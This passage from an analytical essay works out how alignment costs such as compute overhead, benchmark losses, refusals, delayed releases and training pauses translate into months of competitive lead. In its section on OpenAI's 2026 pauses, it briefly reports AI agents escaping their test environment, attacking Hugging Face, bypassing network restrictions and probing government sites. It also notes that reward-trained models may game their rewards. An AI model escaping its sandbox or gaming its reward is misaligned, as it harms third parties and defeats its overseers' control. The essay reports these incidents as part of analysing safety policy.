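Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. The Epoch AI essay gives an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of that scale.

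If algorithmic gains depend on scale, an overhead causes a longer delay than the formula gives, because a developer with a tenth of the compute also loses some of the benefit of its best algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit rises evenly between those points, going from 10^25 operations to 10^24 reduces effective compute by a factor of 13 instead of 10. With sixfold growth, the delay is then 17 months instead of the 15 in the table.

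Scale also affects which growth rate to use. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new software looks 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so by that measure the new software is 2.5 times as efficient.

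If a company's training compute triples, its effective compute grows by 3.3 × 3, or about ten times, and the higher of the two figures belongs in the formula. If its training compute stays flat, only the 2.5 applies. Ho and colleagues assumed that software gains are equally large at every scale because they lacked the data to test this, and they studied a period in which compute was growing. The sixfold row of the table may therefore be too optimistic for a developer that has stopped adding compute.

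### When growth is not steady

Growth can also change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

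Suppose that a given fall in log-perplexity always takes the same multiple of effective compute. Then ln g also rose sevenfold, and the delay from any overhead shrank to a seventh. If g was 3 before, the delay from doubling compute would fall from 7.6 months to 1.1. But g would now be more than 2,000, which is hard to believe as a lasting rate.

A backlog of research may explain part of the jump. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model called Spud then combined two years of research at around the time the trend changed. Progress during the slow period was also faster than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite the nearly three years between them, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. Kaplan (2026)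 points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so it doesn't reflect that progress.

Even so, the jump shows that a yearly average can be misleading when applied to a delay of a few months. A developer can make up for the same overhead in weeks if it falls behind just before a burst of progress, but can need far longer if it falls behind at the start of a plateau.

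### Catching up is faster than leading

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher growth rates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each capability level that some model has already reached, the paper tracks how the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

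The levels varied from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also claimed that the result was driven by two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. A stronger objection is that later models often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use, where the analysis doesn't count it. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and made a forecast for one capability level that implied a thirteenfold fall in a year. MIRI expected twentyfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

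The delay formula should use the slower frontier rate. Using 16 or 60 instead would imply that a doubling of compute delays the leader by only two or three months, but those rates describe how quickly a given level becomes easier to reach once someone has reached it. A follower can use distillation and the leader's published or leaked methods, and it knows that the goal is achievable. A leader that has fallen short of the next level has no such model to learn from, so it has to wait for its own effective compute to grow at the frontier rate.

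The catch-up rate belongs in a different calculation, of how long a follower takes to reach the leader's level. If the follower has 1/m of the compute the leader used, and the compute needed falls by a factor c each year, this takes 12 × ln m / ln c months. With the sevenfold gap in computing capacity between the United States and China, that is 8.4 months if the compute needed falls sixteenfold a year and 5.7 months if it falls sixtyfold. Both figures are close to common estimates of the American lead, but this is partly luck, since national totals are a poor guide to the compute behind any one model, and a follower's own compute grows in the meantime.

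A leader can use the faster rate only if it has already trained an unaligned model internally and wants an aligned one of equal ability. It is then catching up with its own model, and it can use that model's outputs as training data if it trusts them enough.

### Extra compute when a model is in use

An aligned model may also need more compute each time it answers. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance as the percentage of extra inference compute needed to recover it. One way to spend that compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100%.

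Leike's next example contains a small mistake. He supposes that a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. But the model would generate one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra. It generates an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, so the tax is 30%. In general, if a model needs best-of-n on a share p of its tasks, the tax is p × (n − 1).

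This 30% should not go into the delay formula as k = 1.3, because the formula covers compute for training and the 30% is extra compute for serving customers. It doesn't delay the developer's next model, whether or not the developer can get more chips. A developer that can rent more pays for the extra answers and can pass the cost on to its customers. One with a fixed number of serving chips can handle 1/1.3, or 77%, as many requests.

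The commercial damage can still be serious. Leike thinks a company that charges 10% more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run, because those who use a model through a programming interface can switch easily. He also describes DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both rivals became more widely used, though Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways too.

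Inference overhead delays the next model when it takes chips away from that model's development. This happens if a company short of capacity moves chips from research to serving, or if the overhead applies inside training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers before the developer can reward them, so a safeguard that adds 30% to the compute for every training answer raises the compute needed for that whole stage. The formula then applies again, with k adjusted for the stage's share of the total.

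### Converting actual overheads

Some measured overheads amount to very short delays. The steering method in *Emergent Alignment*, described earlier, made fine-tuning take 3% longer. If fine-tuning used a tenth of all training compute, k would be 1.003. With sixfold annual growth, the delay would be about 15 hours. The experiments were small and the overhead could differ for a frontier model, but it would have to be many times higher to matter.

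Safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, cost more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, and give an example of such a disclosure. In it, serving customers takes 19% of the total, classifiers 4%, research and development on capabilities 64%, other research 4%, and 7% is idle. The numbers are illustrative, but the proportions are useful for a conversion. (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a snapshot of the company's real allocation.)

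In this example, classifiers add 4/19, or 21%, to the compute used to serve customers. This extra compute grows with the number of customers. When Larsen and Dean move compute out of capabilities research until serving takes 51%, the classifiers' share rises to 11%, so the ratio of classifier compute to serving compute stays almost the same.

The idle 7% could cover the classifiers in the original split, in which case they would cause no delay. At worst, all of their compute comes out of capabilities research, cutting its share of the total from 68% to 64%. If training runs shrink in the same proportion, k is 68/64, or 1.06. The delay is then 12 days with sixfold growth and 8 days with fifteenfold growth. A rival that runs similar classifiers has a similar delay, so the loss relative to that rival is smaller.

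Those 12 days cover only the smaller training runs. Research compute is also used for experiments that improve software. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. In that model, cutting research compute from 68 points to 64 would slow software progress by 2.7% for as long as the classifiers used those chips.

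## Turning lost capability into months

A developer can also finish a model on time and find that safety training has made it less capable. If the model loses d points on a capability index, and the best models gain b points a year on the same index, then

delay in months = 12 × d / b.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that pace, a developer needs 4.3 months to make up a loss of five points. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At 8 points a year, making up the same loss takes 7.5 months.

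As with a fixed compute overhead, the delay stays at 4.3 months if every new model loses the same five points and the slope doesn't change.

### Choosing the slope

Delay in months, for three losses and three slopes of the ECI:

| Yearly gain of the best models | 1 point lost | 5 points lost | 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points (before April 2024) | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 14 points (trend since September 2024) | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
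| 21 points (November 2025 to November 2026) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The last row's rate of 21 points a year comes from two record scores, Gemini 3 Pro's 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2's 174 a year later. Bogaart and colleagues describe the second score as above the trend for reasoning models. A year that ends on an unusually good release exaggerates the pace, so 21 is probably too high as a lasting rate. But 14 may already be too low. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, quotes another Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year. At present, a five-point loss plausibly amounts to about three to four months.

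Some people use a much steeper slope. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which combines internal and public benchmarks. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, plotted Anthropic's models on it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between some internal models and public ones with the same dates. Using a trend of 29 points a year, dprkay converted these gaps into three weeks of progress. At 14 points a year, the same gaps would equal six weeks.

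Whether the steeper slope will last depends partly on its cause. A common explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes another, based on each company's scores. The 2024 acceleration occurred at OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, there is less reason to expect another doubling soon. As nostalgebraist admits, the data for single companies are sparse, and they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

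These differences between companies affect the conversion. Dividing the d lost points by the developer's own slope gives the time it needs to recover them. The loss in its forward-looking lead is d divided by the rival's slope, because the rival now has d fewer points to gain. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year. Against them, a five-point loss takes 4.5 months off the lead, almost the same as the 4.3 months above. Against a rival that gains 7 points a year, it takes off 8.6 months.

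### How the index combines benchmarks

Because each benchmark separates models only until the best ones approach full marks, a long trend has to combine many of them.

Ho and colleagues do this with a statistical method that resembles chess ratings. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score p follows an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

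A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. When a is large, scores go from near zero to near full marks over a small range of capability. The method fits all the values together to match the published scores as closely as possible. Two models that have never been scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The original study joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way.

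Epoch AI sets the scale's zero and the size of a point by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 came out thirteen and a half months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so each of the 20 points between them corresponds to about three weeks of progress over that period.

Equal gains in points may not reflect equal gains in ability, because the spacing of points depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula for months only requires the slope to be fairly steady over the relevant stretch. A single number also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found a clear acceleration in three: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task models can complete. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as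 fast as other models.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. If safety training damages a skill that improves more slowly, recovering it may take longer than the ECI suggests.

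Small losses are also hard to detect. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, with a 90% range from 158.9 to 164.7. At 14 points a year, that uncertainty equals about two and a half months of progress in each direction. Comparing the published scores of two different models therefore can't reveal a one-month loss from alignment. A developer can measure the loss more precisely by running the same benchmarks on one model before and after its safety training, because both results then share much of the error.

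### Why a drop on one benchmark does not convert directly

Suppose safety training lowers a score from p₀ to p₁. Solving the equation above for C gives the loss in index points:

d = (1/a) × ln[ p₀(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₀)) ].

On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a fall in score from 50% to 45% is a loss of 2.0 index points, or 1.7 months at the current trend. A fall from 95% to 90% is a loss of 7.5 points, or 6.4 months. The same five-percentage-point drop implies a larger loss of capability near the top of the curve because the score responds only weakly to capability there.

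That is of limited use because scores near the top of a benchmark are often the least reliable. One example is MMLU, the broad knowledge test on which DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points after the safety training described earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. A model can't get much above 93% by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

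The ECI scores of the same three models give two ways to convert DeepSeek-R1's 1.3-point loss on MMLU into months, and there's little reason to trust either. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, MMLU rose by 2.3 points and the ECI by 2.6. At that ratio, the loss equals 1.5 index points, or 1.3 months. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, MMLU rose by only 1.5 points while the ECI rose by 8.7, which makes the loss 7.6 index points, or 6.5 months. The first result is a minor delay, while the second is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

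Safety training may also hurt the skill that a single benchmark measures while leaving other skills intact. Sun and colleagues' model lost six points on one coding test, and converting only that loss would greatly overstate the damage. It is better to run a broad set of unsaturated benchmarks before and after safety training, compute both index scores, and convert the difference into months.

### What alignment training has cost so far

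Few published results let us convert lost capability into months. InstructGPT's losses on question answering and translation are the classic example of an alignment tax, but its ECI score is too uncertain to help convert them. Epoch AI gives the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT a score of 104.6, with a 90% range from 80 to 112. At the old slope of 8 points a year, that range covers about four years of progress.

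OpenAI recovered most of the lost capability by mixing in pretraining data, which took some extra compute in a late stage of training that uses relatively little. The overhead formula applies to that extra compute. Developers can often trade a capability loss for extra compute in this way, so a loss should be converted into months only after they have tried the repairs that need little compute. Otherwise the estimate includes months that a more careful method could have avoided.

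The value of d also depends on model size, and even its sign can change. Anthropic found in 2022 that alignment training hurt small models and improved large ones.

With that warning, the formula can be applied to the 2026 experiments on 7-billion-parameter models. It requires a value for the steepness, a, which the experiments don't provide. The best score on the furniture-assembly test described earlier rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, during which the ECI would have risen by about 12 points on trend, suggesting a value of about 0.2. Older benchmarks that took longer to saturate have lower values, perhaps 0.1. The table treats each average score as if it came from one benchmark, and assumes the ECI rises by 14 points a year.

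| Safety training | Average score before and after | Months if a = 0.1 | Months if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8% → 18.5% | 15 | 7.7 |
| Refusals in the model's own words (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8% → 48.7% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Conflicting updates removed (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5% → 64.8% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The results range from a few days to more than a year. The choice of method accounts for most of that range, while the unknown steepness only doubles or halves each entry. The third row used different benchmarks and different safety training from the first two, so comparing it with them isn't a fair comparison of methods. But the first two rows used the same model and safety dataset, and having the model rephrase the examples removed about four fifths of the delay.

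These experiments suggest that a competent developer who only needs to teach a model to refuse harmful requests should expect to lose weeks or less, especially with a large model. A loss of many months is more likely to result from crude training than to be unavoidable.

### Pretraining loss as another yardstick

In late 2026, the leading laboratories began to argue about whether an index of benchmarks is the right scale. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pretraining loss is another name for log-perplexity, so the two measures contain the same information, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely ways to continue the text.

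Pachocki argues for tracking progress in prediction, because most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text. He suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

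OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and when the loss reached about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Loss works better than benchmarks here because it has kept falling, while one benchmark after another became useless as scores approached 100%.

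Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out everything that happens after that stage. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain.

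Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the exchange, reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, went from 130 to 140 while their loss barely changed. Anthropic computed these scores itself and has an obvious interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the scores agree well with Epoch AI's public ones, which are 129 for GPT-4o, 143 for o1, 147 for o3 and 138 for GPT-4.5.

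Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for reward may learn to get it in ways its makers didn't intend. The companies' loss figures aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Mowshowitz adds that the way a model splits text into fragments affects the figures. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

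Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could quite easily make perplexity comparable between companies by creating a shared test set. They worry more about cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one, and an honest change of training objective could have a similar effect. They still support perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme.

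### How much progress loss leaves out

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained base model, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year the best open-weight models gained overall.

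His results changed little whether he measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. At least for the open-weight models he tested, this answers one complaint about OpenAI's curve, that recent models look better at predicting code because developers now train them on more of it.

Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result applies to the leading closed models, but he isn't confident that it does. Companies would put more effort into later training if they couldn't improve pretraining, so the gain at fixed perplexity might rise. But the gain might be lower for a leading company, because distillation can raise the scores of open-weight models without improving their pretraining, and a leading company has no better model to distil.

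A developer that has lost capability to safety training recovers more slowly if it can't improve its pretraining, because of a limit or a shortage of chips. If it gains 6.9 points a year from later training alone, it needs 8.7 months to regain five points. Across Ivanov's range, recovery takes between 6.7 months and a year.

### The same cost in different months

Suppose a developer removes some dangerous material from its pretraining data, and this makes the model's loss 0.01 higher than it would have been. In the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted with Cunningham, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026. At that rate, the increase sets the developer back five and a half months. At the rate since then, 0.156 a year, it sets the developer back a little over three weeks.

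The ECI gives a third estimate. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. If that ratio holds, a 0.01 rise in loss lowers the score by 3.6 points, or 3.1 months of progress at 14 points a year. A ratio from one pair of models is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that the result depends on the yardstick and the period. The estimates for the same filter are three weeks, three months and nearly six months.

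The two measures differ even more when capability is lost after pretraining. If refusal training takes five ECI points off the finished model, the delay is 4.3 months by the ECI and zero by pretraining loss, because the pretrained model is unchanged. A developer that skipped this training would likewise gain no time as measured by loss. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 ECI points, or 19 months at the current trend, but almost not at all in pretraining loss.

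The index is a better default than loss for comparing an alignment cost with a lead, because most alignment training happens after pretraining, customers and rivals see only the finished model, and the published leads are measured on benchmarks. Loss is more useful inside a single company, for changes to pretraining that are too small to show up in a benchmark score. The result still depends on the test text. OpenAI measures loss on code, so removing texts about dangerous biology might hardly affect its figure, even if the model lost much of its biology knowledge.

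Whichever metric a developer chooses, it should use the same one for the capability loss and the lead. If a five-point loss equals 4.3 months on the ECI, the developer should compare it with the lead on the ECI, not with a shorter lead from Artificial Analysis's index. Mixing metrics can make the same safety measure appear to use up a small part of the lead or all of it.

### Refusals and other narrow losses

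A model that refuses some legitimate requests gets lower scores, and the formula converts the drop into months. Suppose a model gets 90% of the answers right on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1. If it starts to refuse one question in fifty at random, its score falls to 88.2%, which converts to 1.6 months. If it had been getting 98% right, the same refusal rate would convert to six months. But the developer has lost no capability, because the refusals affect only one version of the model, and even that version can still answer the questions it refuses.

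Such refusals needn't reduce a company's research lead, because it can give its own staff a version without them and continue work on the next model at the same speed. Comparisons of capability should then use that version, as the British and American institutes did when they tested American models with safeguards off. Customers still get a worse product, and if enough of them leave, the company will have less money for chips. The conversion into months should be based on that loss of compute.

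The case is different when the refusals interfere with the company's own work. Safety training that makes a model decline to write attacks on software might also make it decline to test the company's defences. If staff have no other version of the model, they must do those tasks themselves or use an older model. The delay then depends on how much of their research needs the refused tasks, which a benchmark average doesn't measure.

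Refusal training can also damage abilities it was not meant to affect, as the short refusals did in Xie and colleagues' experiment. To distinguish lost ability from unwillingness to answer, a developer can count refusals separately and measure accuracy on the questions the model does answer. If that accuracy is unchanged, most of the apparent delay comes from how refusals were scored. If it has fallen, the model has probably lost ability, and the formula should include that loss.

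Sometimes a developer removes an ability entirely, for example by leaving material on dangerous viruses out of the training data. Even its internal models then lack that ability unless they undergo new training. Whether this shortens the lead depends on what the rivals are competing for. In a race to automate AI research, knowledge of virology helps very little, so removing it causes almost no delay. But a company that sells models to drug developers could fall well behind in that market without its position on the general index changing.

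## Turning slower research and delayed releases into months

Some alignment costs are already measured in months. A developer may spend two extra months testing a model, or delay a training run by six weeks. But two extra months of testing might not reduce the developer's lead at all, or might reduce it by two months for every model it trains, depending on what has to wait while the safety work is done.

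### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before it. If a task on the critical path takes a week longer, the whole project finishes a week later. A task off the path has slack, so it delays the project only if it overruns by more than that slack.

Suppose a developer trains one model after another on a single cluster of chips, and each run takes four months. A separate team, with its own chips, tests each finished model for a month before release. The developer considers extending each test to three months. The table counts months from the start of the first run.

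| | One month of tests, during the next run | Three months of tests, during the next run | Three months of tests, before the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | trained 4, released 5 | trained 4, released 7 | trained 4, released 7 |
| Model 2 | trained 8, released 9 | trained 8, released 11 | trained 11, released 14 |
| Model 3 | trained 12, released 13 | trained 12, released 15 | trained 18, released 21 |

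If the longer tests run alongside the next training run, every release comes two months late but training stays on schedule. If the developer waits for the results before starting the next run, the third model finishes training six months late, and the delay grows by three months with each further model. The developer may have a good reason to wait, because the tests could reveal a fault in the training method that the next run would repeat.

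The slack in the middle column is limited. If tests take five months and the team can test only one model at a time, finished models have to wait. The first release comes four months late, the second five months late and the third six, although training is still on time.

Real companies fall between these columns. They run several projects at once, and some engineers work on both training and safety. Even if a chart shows a test as independent of the next training run, the test can delay it by taking up the people the run needs.

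### Delayed releases

The time-to-deployment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures how long alignment delays a release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. The steps of alignment training must run in sequence, but they can overlap with the pretraining of the next model. In the four-month schedule above, a model that needs nine months of alignment work goes on sale in month 13, after the developer has trained the next two models. If alignment takes three months, the model goes on sale in month 7, before its successor is trained. The six months saved matter a lot to customers, but training finishes on the same dates in both cases.

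That separation is weaker now than it was for GPT-3. Much of a model's capability now comes from reinforcement learning runs, and OpenAI applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of those runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Alignment work that is part of a training run is harder to do in parallel with it.

A developer that delays a release mainly loses revenue and users. Leike points out that each day of delay loses money if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". A company can lose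 this lead in customers and sales while its research stays ahead.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, and general customers had to wait nine weeks, until June, for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic's own staff already had Mythos Preview, so the wait gave them no reason to stop work on its successors. If nine weeks is the length of the delay, it shortened Anthropic's lead in released models by nine weeks and left its internal lead unchanged. (Some of that time may have gone into developing Fable 5 itself, in which case the safety delay was shorter.)

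Holding a model back can protect a lead over rivals that rely on distillation. But lost sales can slow research by reducing the budget for chips. If effective compute grows sixfold a year and a late release cuts the compute available for the next model by 5%, the overhead formula gives a delay of ten days.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice within three months, delaying development as well as release. The first halt came after its AI agents escaped their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to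 frontier research".

OpenAI continued much of its research, however, training at a smaller scale and moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest in data going back to January 2025. This count doesn't measure the experiments' size or usefulness, but it suggests that researchers still had plenty to do after OpenAI halted its biggest runs.

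The second pause came after an agent got around the network restrictions of its training environment on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause affected only internal development, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the incident it began.

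Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). That is plausible, but they give no number. Their essay also argues for safety standards shared by all labs, and that argument is stronger if a lab that pauses alone loses ground to competitors.

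We can't tell from public scores how much lead OpenAI lost. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a pause that month could hardly have affected the model's score. The pause may have contributed to Anthropic's five-point lead on the ECI in November, but the American labs had been overtaking one another all autumn.

OpenAI could have lost more time than the pause, because 北京商报 reports that it abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more alignment measures. If that run had already taken three weeks, OpenAI lost about a month including the pause, minus whatever it could reuse. The new safeguards also keep using compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If such inference made up half of the compute for a new model, monitoring would add 10% to the total. If compute grows sixfold a year, that is a one-off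 delay of about 19 days, which is longer than the September pause.

OpenAI's position changed less relative to Anthropic than to a rival that kept training, because Anthropic had slowed down too. Nolan (2026) reported on September 2, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some advanced training. If one company stops for eleven days and its rival for five, the gap between them changes by six days, rather than the full eleven it would change by if the rival never stopped.

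A developer with a lead of only a few weeks could take one short pause and stay ahead. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. The two-week halt and the September pause lasted 20 to 25 days in total, within about three months. If a developer lost that many days every three months and had no other useful work for its chips, its progress would slow by about 25%, and a three-month lead would last about a year.

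### A postponed training run

Anthropic planned its next delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was putting off a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the decision. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining moved from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

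Pretraining is usually on the critical path, so this delays development. It may still reduce the lead by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods before the run starts. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are about 23% more efficient. The model is finished late but is better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Meanwhile, the company has to use its older models, and it wastes compute unless it finds another use for the chips.

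Those savings depend on capabilities research continuing at full speed. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. It isn't obvious how many months of delay moving people or chips like this causes, so estimating the delay requires a model of how research works.

### Moving research compute to safety

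If a developer permanently moves a fifth of its research compute from capabilities to safety, a simple estimate is that it loses a fifth of each month's progress, or 2.4 months a year. After five years, it would be a year behind. This assumes that progress is proportional to research compute and that later work never makes up for the loss.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different assumption, borrowed from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of a developer's algorithms and E the compute it spends on experiments. Then

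dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where θ is a constant, and β and λ are positive. The exponent λ determines how much extra compute speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, four times the compute doubles the pace. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β.

More experimental compute raises the growth rate, and more past progress lowers it. If E grows by a factor h every year, the two effects eventually balance. For the growth rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, which means that

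growth rate of A = (λ/β) × ln h.

Whitfill and colleagues use this result to forecast what happens if compute grows more slowly. They don't discuss moving compute to safety, but the resulting delay can be calculated from the same equations.

If the developer moves a share s to safety, its experimental compute falls to (1 − s)E. Progress slows at first. But the developer has then found fewer of the easier ideas, so its remaining compute achieves more than it would have done further along. Since that compute still grows by a factor h each year, the growth rate of A returns to its old value. What remains is a lower level of A, by a factor of (1 − s)^(λ/β). The time needed to make up this shortfall is its logarithm divided by the growth rate, and λ/β appears in both and cancels:

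delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln h.

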